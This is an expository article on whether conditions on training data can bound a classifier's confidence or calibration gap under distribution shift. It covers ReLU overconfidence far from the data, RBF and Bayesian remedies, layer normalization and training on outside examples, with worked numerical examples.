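# Training-data conditions that bound a classifier's confidence under distribution shift

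## What confidence is, and what a guarantee about it says

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object or a patient's record to one of several diagnoses. Engineers usually collect inputs with the correct class (the label) attached, and a learning method adjusts the program, today typically a neural network, until its answers fit this training data. A classifier normally also outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability it assigns to the class it picked.

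People and other programs act on a classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where control should pass to a doctor when confidence is low. This works only while confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and it may no longer match when the inputs in use differ from the training data. For example, a hospital might start taking different patients, and the classifier might still report 0.95 confidence when far fewer than 95% of those answers are right. Which conditions on the training data, if any, guarantee that confidence stays within stated limits after such a change?

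The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a broader version of this question in the research agenda for its grant programme, the Alignment Project. Among problems with no known prior work, AISI's *Learning Theory* lists the problem of engineering a data distribution so that the resulting model has specified properties. A limit on confidence is about the simplest such property to write down, so it is a reasonable test of how much the choice of data can guarantee.

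### From scores to confidence

For a problem with K classes, the last layer of a neural network produces K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, one per class. These are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. With K classes, confidence is always at least 1/K, because the largest of K numbers that add up to 1 is at least 1/K. It equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal.

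According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), softmax outputs such as 0.67 have the mathematical form of probabilities but do not necessarily match the true probabilities of the classes, and networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the way networks are trained. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. It keeps falling as that probability rises, from about 0.105 at 0.9 to 0.010 at 0.99. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the logits further apart. The network's confidence then rises on new inputs too, whether or not its accuracy on them improves.

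### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In symbols, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p

A classifier that gives 1,000 answers, each at a confidence of 0.9, is calibrated on those data if 900 of them are right. Suppose that after a shift it gives another 1,000 answers at 0.9, and 700 are right. The calibration gap, the difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency, has grown from 0 to 0.2, but no one could tell this from the outputs alone.

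The "Pr" in the definition is taken over some distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on both the classifier and the distribution. The same network can be calibrated on one hospital's patients and badly miscalibrated on another's.

Nobody can compute the definition exactly from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share the same value. The standard workaround is to sort answers into bins, such as those between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. In the example, every answer falls into one bin, so the ECE equals that bin's gap, which is 0 before the shift and 0.2 after it. Suppose we add 1,000 answers at 0.6, of which 600 are right. The ECE after the shift drops to 0.1,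 although the answers at 0.9 are still overconfident by 0.2. Guo and colleagues therefore also describe the maximum calibration error for high-stakes uses. It is the largest gap in any bin, and here it stays at 0.2.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10% for most networks tested on a range of image and text datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while a much older and less accurate five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%. These tests involved no distribution shift, so a network covered by a guarantee about shifted data may already be miscalibrated before the data shifts.

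ECE is also sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. If it rains every second day and a forecaster always announces 50%, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead announces 50.001% on rainy days and 49.999% on dry days, the unbinned ECE jumps from 0 to almost 0.5, because each forecast now corresponds to a single outcome. Binning hides the jump but makes the result depend on where the bin edges lie. A second weakness, more important for what follows, is that calibration averages over everyone who receives the same forecast, so a small group of patients with an unusual medical history can get misleading risk estimates while the overall figure looks fine.

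Temperature scaling, the common fix for miscalibration, divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The logits keep their order, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Engineers choose T to minimise the loss on held-out labelled data, and for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the held-out data and the later data come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on the old data stays fixed when the distribution changes. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that even the more elaborate variants for networks on graphs, which choose a separate temperature for each node, also fail when the distribution shifts.

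### The ways in which data can shift

P is the distribution of the training data, and Q is the distribution of the data the classifier is used on. Both are distributions over pairs of an input x and a label y. P is the product of P(x), which is how common the input is, and P(y|x), which is how probable the label is given the input, and Q factors the same way. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

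In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a stop sign is the same in both settings.

A change in the mix of inputs can produce the drop from 900 right answers to 700, even if the classifier and the relation between inputs and labels stay the same. Suppose the inputs that the classifier answers with 0.9 confidence are either easy, in which case it is always right, or hard, in which case it is right 60% of the time. In the training distribution, 750 of every 1,000 are easy and 250 are hard, which gives 750 + 150 = 900 right answers. In use, 250 are easy and 750 are hard, which gives 250 + 450 = 700. The hard inputs have become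 three times as common (a density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), of 3).

Other covariate shifts do not change calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that the observed label frequencies for a given classifier output stay the same after the shift if and only if the average true label probabilities over the inputs receiving that output are the same under P and Q. In their example, the inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The classifier's output and the true probabilities depend only on an input's distance from zero, and the shift does not change how those distances are distributed, so the frequencies stay the same. The calibration gap is still not zero, because the true frequency is 0.5 where the classifier outputs 0.75, both before and after the shift. The theorem's condition therefore ensures that calibration is preserved,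 whether it is good or bad. The condition also depends on Q, so nobody can verify it from training data alone.

Under label shift, the share of each class changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In an influenza epidemic, more patients have influenza, but influenza causes fever at the same rate as before. Suppose 80% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If one patient in ten has influenza, then out of 1,000 patients, 80 have a fever with influenza and 90 have a fever without it, so the best answer for a feverish patient is "not influenza", with a confidence of 0.53. If half the patients have influenza, the counts are 400 and 50, and a classifier that still gives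 that answer with that confidence is right 11% of the time.

A conditional shift is any change in P(y|x). For example, if an office decides to count newsletters as spam, the correct labels change even though the messages don't. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "conditional shift" and "concept shift" interchangeably. Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, as in the influenza example, so it is a restricted kind of conditional shift in which only the K class shares are unknown. Without some such restriction, observing only the inputs is not enough to handle a conditional shift, because the inputs need not change.

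Finally, an input may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a source the training data did not represent. Often it belongs to none of the known classes, like the Chinese traffic sign that Hodge and colleagues imagine in front of a car built for the European market. The classifier must still pick one of the known classes, so its prediction is wrong.

### Two meanings of "within bounds"

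A requirement that confidence stay within bounds can mean two different things. A confidence ceiling requires that confidence not exceed a stated value c on a stated set of inputs. A bound on the calibration gap requires that stated probability and observed frequency differ by at most ε under the distribution Q.

In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) prove that their classifier, given M classes, has a confidence of at most (1 + ε)/M on every input far enough from the training data. The theorem includes a formula for how far is enough. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.11. A companion result bounds confidence over a whole ball of inputs around a given point, which is a much stronger guarantee than low confidence at the point itself. The experiments show the difference. Meinke and Hein started from images of pure noise and searched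 the surrounding ball for the input with the highest confidence. Every other method they tested failed on at least one dataset, while their own classifier stayed under its proven bound. The bound holds by construction, because the classifier blends the network's output with a uniform prediction of 1/M for each class, and the uniform part dominates far from the data. An ordinary ReLU network, by contrast, becomes more confident there.

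*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for the calibration gap. The method takes a finished classifier and a set of held-out labelled examples, sorts the classifier's answers into bins, and uses the number of right answers in each bin to compute an interval for the bin's true accuracy, with an exact formula for binomial counts. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true accuracies at once. For a single bin with 900 right answers out of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that later data come from the same one. In the running example, accuracy after the shift is 0.7, far outside the interval. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the distribution stays the same.

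A ceiling on confidence doesn't guarantee a small gap between confidence and accuracy, nor does a small gap guarantee a ceiling. A classifier with confidence 0.5 on inputs it gets right 95% of the time meets a ceiling of 0.5 but has a gap of 0.45. If its confidence on unfamiliar inputs is 0.99 and it gets 99% of them right, it has no gap but exceeds any ceiling below 0.99. The two guarantees are most similar on inputs that belong to no known class, where every answer is wrong and lower confidence always means a smaller gap. The gap on these inputs is still at least 1/K, because accuracy is zero and confidence is at least 1/K.

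They also call for different evidence. A ceiling concerns the outputs alone, input by input, so one can test it without labels. A gap is an average over Q, and measuring it takes labelled examples from Q, which are exactly what is missing when a classifier first meets new conditions. (A third kind of guarantee, conformal prediction, which Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, review, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It bounds neither confidence nor the gap.)

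### The classifier that always answers 1/K

Both guarantees are easy to meet if nothing else is required. A classifier that ignores its input, picks one of the K classes at random and reports a confidence of 1/K meets both, though it is useless. No classifier can have lower confidence, so it meets any ceiling that a classifier could meet. It is also perfectly calibrated, because a random pick is right one time in K whatever the mix of labels. The gap therefore stays at zero under every covariate, label and conditional shift, as long as each input belongs to one of the K classes. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day, and Park and colleagues make it about the interval from 0 to 1, which always contains the true accuracy.

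So a guarantee about confidence has to come with a requirement of accuracy on the familiar data. For a ceiling on confidence, accuracy alone is not quite enough. Dividing an accurate network's logits by a very large temperature leaves its answers and accuracy unchanged, but brings its confidence close to 1/K on every input, familiar or not, so that confidence no longer separates good answers from bad. A ceiling on unfamiliar inputs is useful only if confidence on familiar ones is high and justified, so the classifier should also have a small calibration gap on data from P.

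### The form of a guarantee

With these pieces in place, a guarantee of the kind in question reads as follows:

Learning method A trains a classifier on n examples drawn from a distribution P. The guarantee is that, for every P in a set C, the classifier has probability at least 1 − δ of satisfying the bound on every distribution Q in a set S(P) of permitted shifts.

The bound is either a ceiling on confidence or a limit on the gap, together with the required accuracy on P. The guarantee allows a failure probability δ because a training set can be unrepresentative by chance. With δ = 0.05, at most one training set in twenty may produce a classifier that violates the bound under at least one permitted shift.

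Three parts of the sentence are open to choice: the data condition C, the learning method A and the permitted shifts S(P). A claim that leaves out any of them is incomplete. "Diverse data makes confidence reliable", for example, leaves out the learning method and the permitted shifts. There are also trade-offs among the three. Park and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution, so their C contains every P, but their S(P) contains only P. Meinke and Hein allow any input beyond a certain distance and also assume little about the data. Their theorem depends on the learning method, which builds the fall in confidence to 1/M into the classifier. Neither result relies much on the data condition, and how much a data condition could contribute is an open question.

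Some data conditions are easier to check than others. An engineer can check a condition on the finite dataset by computation, for example that no two training images with different labels lie closer together than a distance r, or that a tenth of the examples come from outside the task. A condition on the distribution P usually can't be checked this way. Suppose a guarantee requires that P give night-time photographs a probability of at least one in a thousand, and a sample of 1,000 photographs contains none. The requirement may still hold, since if the probability is exactly one in a thousand, a sample of that size contains no such photographs about 37% of the time. Conditions on P(y|x) are even harder to check because, as Gopalan and Hu stress, the data contain labels, not the probabilities behind them. If a photograph occurs once in the training set with the label "wolf", the true probability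 of that label could be 1, but it could also be 0.6.

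## Why data alone do not settle confidence where there are none

Suppose a classifier is trained only on daytime photographs and then used at night. The region of input space containing night-time photographs has no training examples. No condition on the training data can tell us anything about the calibration gap there, whatever the learning method. Whether such a condition can guarantee a ceiling on confidence there depends on the learning method, and for the most common kind of neural network it cannot.

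### Two worlds with the same training data

Let R be the region with no training data, and suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1. Two possible worlds, A and B, are identical outside R, but every input in R has label 1 in A and label 0 in B.

1. The training distribution P gives R no probability, so training sets follow the same distribution in both worlds.
2. A learning method has only the training set and its own random choices to work from. Given the same ones, it produces the same classifier in both worlds.
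3. For an input in R, this classifier gives class 1 some probability p.
4. The frequency of class 1 in R is 1 in world A and 0 in world B, so p is off by 1 − p in world A and by p in world B.
5. In one of the two worlds, p is therefore off by max(p, 1 − p), which is at least one half.

The best available answer is p = 0.5, which is off by one half in both worlds. A classifier that answers 0.95 is off by 0.95 in world B. More daytime photographs, cleaner labels or greater variety would not help, because any condition on the training data that holds in one world also holds in the other. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, because both worlds satisfy that assumption and the training data carry no information about P(y|x) in regions where they have no inputs.

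The damage is proportional to how often inputs fall in R. If a tenth of the inputs in use fall in R, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the expected calibration error of its class-1 probabilities is still at least 0.05 in one of the worlds. The learning method is also in the same position as in step 2 when R is possible but rare under P and the training set happens to contain no examples from it.

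The classifier that picks a class at random and reports 1/K is only an apparent counterexample. Its confidence always equals its accuracy, but this is because its answers are random. With two classes, it is right half the time in both worlds, but the probability of 0.5 it gives class 1 is still off by one half, because the inputs all have the same label. A classifier that gives one fixed answer throughout R has an accuracy there of 1 or 0, depending on the world, so any confidence is off by at least one half in one of the worlds. With ten classes, the two kinds of guarantee conflict. A confidence of 0.1 satisfies the lowest possible ceiling, but the gap is 0.9 if the answer is right throughout R. The confidence with the smallest worst-case gap is 0.5.

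A world in which stop signs turn into something else at sunset is contrived, but the daytime photographs do not rule it out. Ruling it out requires assuming that labels at night are related to labels by day in a particular way, and any guarantee must explicitly include that assumption. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, make the same point about networks that predict numbers: outside the data, what counts as good extrapolation is unknown without further assumptions, and for some datasets continuing a linear trend indefinitely is correct.

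An assumption of this kind can be modest. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at the edge of the data and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Two units into R, it must lie between 0.7 and 1, so a classifier that outputs 0.85 is off by at most 0.15. Nine units in, the true probability can again be anywhere from 0 to 1, so even the safest output, 0.5, can be off by 0.5. Other assumptions restrict the hypothesis class so that classifiers that agree on the data cannot differ too much elsewhere.

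A ceiling on confidence is still possible. The learning method can output 0.5 throughout R in both worlds, which satisfies any ceiling that a two-class classifier can satisfy. The remaining question is whether ordinary training produces that output.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large family of networks, training data alone do not settle confidence in regions without data. The proof relies on the geometry of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a component that outputs max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

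A ReLU network alternates between affine steps, which multiply by weights and add constants, and ReLU steps. Fix which of its units are on (passing their value through) and which are off (outputting zero). With that pattern fixed, every step is affine, so the whole network is affine, and its logits have the form

f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row of slopes per class and a is a list of constants. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, a convex set with flat sides. So the network is piecewise affine: it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine on each. Convolutions, skip connections and max or average pooling preserve this property, so the result covers many image classifiers.

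As α grows from zero, the ray αx through an input x can cross from one linear region into another, but it cannot return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and so contains every point between any two of its points. There are finitely many regions, so the ray makes finitely many crossings and then stays in one region for all larger α.

In that last region, the logit of class k along the ray is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its inner product with x. Let k* be the class for which this inner product is largest. Its lead over another class l is

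α⟨v_k* − v_l, x⟩ + (a_k* − a_l)

The first term grows without limit and the second is constant, so each lead goes to infinity. Softmax depends only on these differences between logits. The probability of class k* is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As every lead goes to infinity, the sum goes to zero and confidence tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between them would stay constant, and with equal constants confidence would level off at 0.5. Hein and colleagues regard the condition as very weak and say it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. Under this condition, the conclusion holds for almost every x. The exceptions, directions in which two different rows give exactly the same growth, have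 measure zero.

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly confidence can approach 1 away from the training data. Let the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, with class 1 mostly on the right, and let the network have two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Suppose that after training, the logit for class 1 exceeds the logit for class 0 by 0.5x. Confidence is then 0.73 at x = 2, within the training range, but 0.993 at x = 10 and 0.99995 at x = 20, both well outside it. If inputs near 20 all belong to class 0, the gap between confidence and accuracy there is almost 1, twice the unavoidable one half. Temperature scaling only moves the problem farther from the data. With a temperature of 10, confidence reaches 0.99995 at x = 200 instead of x = 20.

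The theorem has no premise about the training data. It applies whether a network is trained on a thousand examples or a billion, and even if they include noise or outlier images, because training changes the weights but leaves the network piecewise affine. A training set could make the theorem inapplicable only by forcing identical rows in the outer regions, and Hein and colleagues say it is completely open how training could enforce that.

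The convexity argument also holds when only one coordinate of the input grows, from any starting point, provided the slopes along that coordinate differ between classes. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, apply this to a case where the growing coordinate is time. Their classifier predicts a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. The training scans come from 2005 to 2008, and two of the test sets come from 2016 to 2022 and from 2023 to 2025. A scan can look ordinary even when the date is far outside the training range, and Hoffmann and Klein prove that standard ReLU classifiers become overconfident in such long-term predictions.

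### A network whose confidence falls back to 1/K

Overconfidence far away is a property of the function class, and older kinds of network do not share it. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The number γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the weights α_kl come from training. Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero, so every logit is too, and softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

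Hein and colleagues also quantify "far". Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let α be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability at x lies within ε of 1/K. With γ = 1, α = 10, K = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.16. Beyond it, confidence is at most 0.11.

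On the same one-dimensional task, an RBF network with one bump at 2 for class 1 and another at −2 for class 0 might have a logit difference of 5 exp(−(x − 2)²) − 5 exp(−(x + 2)²). Its confidence is 0.993 at x = 2, where the ReLU network's is 0.73, but it falls to 0.5002 at x = 5. Both networks classify the training inputs in the same way, so those inputs and labels cannot explain why, far from the training inputs, the ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 while the RBF network's approaches 0.5.

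The distance from the data at which confidence is low depends on the training inputs, through r, and on the fitted weights, through α. Longer training or weaker regularisation can make the weights larger, and raising α from 10 to 1,000 increases the distance from 2.16 to about 3.04 units. An engineer can compute the ceiling after training, but not from the dataset alone. Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein's classifier, which has a uniform component that dominates far from the data, is one answer to it.

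### Bounded inputs

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the ReLU theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs. Brightness values in a photograph, for example, lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying them by 10,000 would not produce a valid photograph.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the picture of confidence rising with distance from the training data is misleading for real images. A network's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, z, and each logit is the product of the length of z, the length of a class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Training tunes the earlier layers to detect features that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image mostly lacks those features, so its z tends to be shorter, which lowers confidence in the same way as a higher softmax temperature. On common benchmarks,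 the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one is between 75% and 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pearce and colleagues attribute failures of confidence more to overlap, where the network gives an unfamiliar image much the same z as familiar ones, than to extrapolation.

Measurements in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) fit both accounts. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 97.1% on new photographs of the same kind and 62.5% on images of house numbers. Its confidence was 98.7% on random noise multiplied by 2,000, which is no longer an image. So the theorem is correct about inputs very far from the training data, but real unfamiliar images are not that far away.

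This weakens the theorem as an explanation of everyday overconfidence, but it does not set a ceiling on confidence. An average of 62.5% is high for answers that are all wrong, and a ceiling must hold for every image in the stated set. In the *Supplement* to the ReLU paper, Hein and colleagues show photographs of objects to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's highest confidence is 99.60%, for a photograph that looks nothing like a digit.

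In practice, some inputs can fall far outside the training data. Dates, prices, blood values and sensor readings have no fixed upper limit, and a faulty sensor can report a number thousands of times too large.

### Bounded logits

Layer normalization, a step in many current networks, also prevents the theorem from applying. For each input, it takes the values in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting vector of n values always has Euclidean length √n, however large the original values were, so everything computed afterwards, including the logits, stays within fixed limits. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) derive this exception in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* from the lemma that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the largest logit and the others grows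 without limit. Batch normalization does not have this effect because it rescales by statistics of the training data, so an extreme new input remains extreme.

But a limit on the logits can still allow confidence close to 1. With two classes, a logit difference of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995. With ten classes, a lead of 10 over each of the others gives 0.9996. To keep a ten-class network's confidence below 0.9 everywhere, the largest logit must never lead every other logit by more than about 4.4.

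A tight limit on the logits would also restrict confidence on familiar inputs. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 the median confidence of its trained classifiers exceeds 0.99999, which requires a logit lead of more than 11 over every other class. A layer-normalized network that is equally confident on ordinary photographs needs a limit loose enough to allow such leads, and that limit then permits a confidence of 0.9999 on any other input. With layer normalization, confidence is no longer certain to approach 1, but it can still come very close.

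Ziomek and colleagues give an explicit bound for very wide networks that predict numbers. In the limit of infinite width, they show that the average output of a fully trained network with at least one layer normalization, over random starting weights, can never exceed

√(C · max|y| / λ_min) · n

in size. Here n is the number of training examples, max|y| the largest target value, C a constant that depends on the architecture, and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similar the training inputs are to one another, as the network measures similarity. Without layer normalization, there are finite datasets for which the average output grows without limit.

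This result comes closest so far to a condition on data, since n, max|y| and λ_min can all be computed from the training set once the architecture is fixed. But the bound is loose, as Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge. With C = 1, targets no larger than 1, λ_min = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, it is 10,000. Adding examples raises it further, and so do near-duplicates among the training inputs, which push λ_min towards zero. The theorem also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, even with layer normalization, no single bound holds for every setting of the weights that minimises the training loss.

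Their experiments show how boundedness can help. They trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation in this measure among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for a network without it. On small proteins, the two did about equally well. These results are evidence about accuracy rather than confidence, and the improvement depends on large proteins not having extreme values of the target. A bounded network would be the wrong choice for a task where the trend continued beyond the training data.

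Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, normally contain layer normalization. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to wide networks that include attention, the transformer's central operation, provided the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. A language model's input also consists of words or word fragments from a finite list, so it cannot be scaled along a ray. The ReLU theorem is therefore of little use for such models, but the argument from two worlds applies to them unchanged.

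TabPFN is a transformer for tabular data that receives the training examples as part of its input and makes predictions without adjusting its weights. *TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling* (2026) used it to distinguish clay from sand based on two ground measurements, with 16 training samples. Its probability moved towards 0.5 in corners of the plot far from both classes. *TabPFN* (2025) compared the model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, on predicting numbers from inputs outside the training range, and found TabPFN's uncertainty estimates markedly better calibrated. These are observations on small problems, and no theorem supports them. In the soil example, the two-worlds argument allows no better answer than one near 0.5, which is still off by one half if the ground in such a corner is all sand.

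### An extra class that wins far away

If piecewise affine logits cause the problem, one can add a logit that grows faster. PreLoad, a method by Rashid and colleagues, does this by giving a classifier with K classes an extra class that means "none of these". Let G(x) be the list of values in the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of these values, while the extra class's logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights, plus a constant. As the values in G(x) become large, the sum of squares outgrows any weighted sum of the values themselves.

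Rashid and colleagues prove that with this extra class, the probability of an ordinary class can never tend to 1 along a ray, whatever network produces G(x). For ReLU networks, they also prove that the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the two ordinary classes have logits of 0.25x and −0.25x, so that their difference is still 0.5x, and the extra class has a logit of 0.02x² − 4. At x = 2, class 1 has a probability of 0.72, almost as before. At x = 10, its probability is 0.98, although there are no data there. It falls to 0.73 at x = 20 and below 0.01 at x = 30. The theorem guarantees that the probability eventually falls, but the distance at which it starts to fall depends on the fitted weights, as in the RBF formula.

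Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 assorted images from outside the task to make it useful closer to the data. They then set the acceptance threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and measure the percentage of unfamiliar ones that also pass. For noise multiplied by 10,000, at least 99.4% passed with standard networks on all five datasets tested, and 0% passed with PreLoad. For realistic unfamiliar images, PreLoad cut the rate from 51.1% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

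The squares explain only the far-away result. On CIFAR-10, a plain "none" class trained on the same outside images but without squares let through 5.7% of realistic unfamiliar images, so the improvement on those came from the outside training images. On the scaled noise, the plain version's rate varied widely, from 0% on handwritten digits to 80% on house numbers. Rashid and colleagues also measured calibration on rotated digits and corrupted photographs, which still belong to known classes. A version of PreLoad added to an already trained network had the lowest calibration error for digits rotated by more than 30 degrees, but methods without an extra class did better on the corrupted photographs. No theorem covers these cases, and given the two worlds, none could without a further assumption.

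### Averaging over many possible weights

Training normally produces one setting of the weights. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over settings and average their predictions. Settings that give similar predictions on the training examples can give different predictions far from the data, and averaging should then lower confidence.

For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues show how far this goes when the distribution over the weights is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the slope has mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. To a good approximation, averaging replaces the logit difference 0.5x with

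z(x) = 0.5x / √(1 + (π/8) s²x²)

The numerator grows in proportion to x, and for large x so does the denominator, so the ratio approaches 0.5 / (s√(π/8)). With s = 0.5, confidence cannot exceed 0.83 for any positive x. With s = 0.1, the limit is 0.9997. The general theorem has the same form and holds even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution.

This ceiling is below 1, but its height depends on how uncertain the weights are. More training data normally narrow the distribution over the weights. For a fixed mean slope, this raises the ceiling and so weakens the guarantee for unfamiliar inputs.

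Kristiadi and colleagues put a probability distribution over the last layer's weights and tuned its width using noise images. In two-class tasks, this lowered confidence on noise multiplied by 100 from 98.8–100% to 50.6–67.5%. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for one pair of handwritten digits, although the method leaves the predicted classes unchanged. The theory does not cover more than two classes, and results there were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered average confidence to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but confidence stayed at 99.9% for the network trained on ten handwritten digits. A method that puts a distribution over the weights of all layers takes more computation, but it reduced the figure for digits to 55.6%.

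Hoffmann and Klein use the last-layer approach to predict disease and prove that, in this setting, it is less overconfident in the long term than the same model with fixed weights. Combining several separately trained networks is a weaker remedy. Far from the data, each ReLU network becomes certain of some class, so the average confidence of five networks in a class approaches the fraction of them that choose it, which is 1 if they all agree. More generally, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that other common measures of uncertainty for ReLU networks, including those that combine several networks, also converge to fixed values far from the data.

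Confidence falls to 1/K only if the variance of the logits grows faster than the square of the distance from the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator in z(x) then grows like x^1.5 while the numerator still grows like x, so z(x) shrinks like 1/√x and confidence tends to one half, or to 1/K with more classes. The proof uses standard approximations for the averaged prediction. The method works on a network that has already been trained.

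The decline can be slow. If the added variance is 0.01x³ and the slope itself has no variance, confidence in the example is 0.85 at x = 20, 0.69 at x = 100 and 0.52 at x = 10,000. A larger added variance speeds up the decline but may also lower confidence near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues found this trade-off when they tuned the variance with unfamiliar images. Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved, but calibration on familiar ones became slightly worse, and the effect was stronger when the tuning images were more like the training data.

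## Training on examples from outside the task

Ordinary training never penalises high confidence on inputs that belong to none of the classes, because the training set contains no such inputs. One remedy is to add them to the task's labelled examples, each with a target probability of 1/K for every class, where K is the number of classes. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs might also train on photographs of teapots, each labelled half cat and half dog.

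### A loss with two parts

Training minimises the sum of two averages:

(average of −log p_y(x) over the task examples) + λ · (average of L_out(x) over the outside examples)

The first average is the usual loss, where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the right class. The number λ sets the weight of the outside examples and is usually 1. A common choice for the second loss is

L_out(x) = −(1/K) · (log p_1(x) + … + log p_K(x))

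which is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.30. If the network gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the loss is 6.12. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the confidence instead. As Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) note in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, both versions have their minimum at 1/K and typically differ little in practice.

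Let p_in(x) be the density of an input x among the task examples and p_out(x) its density among the outside examples. If the network could choose its output separately for every input, the first version of the loss would be smallest at

p(y|x) = (p_in(x) · P(y|x) + λ · p_out(x) / K) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x))

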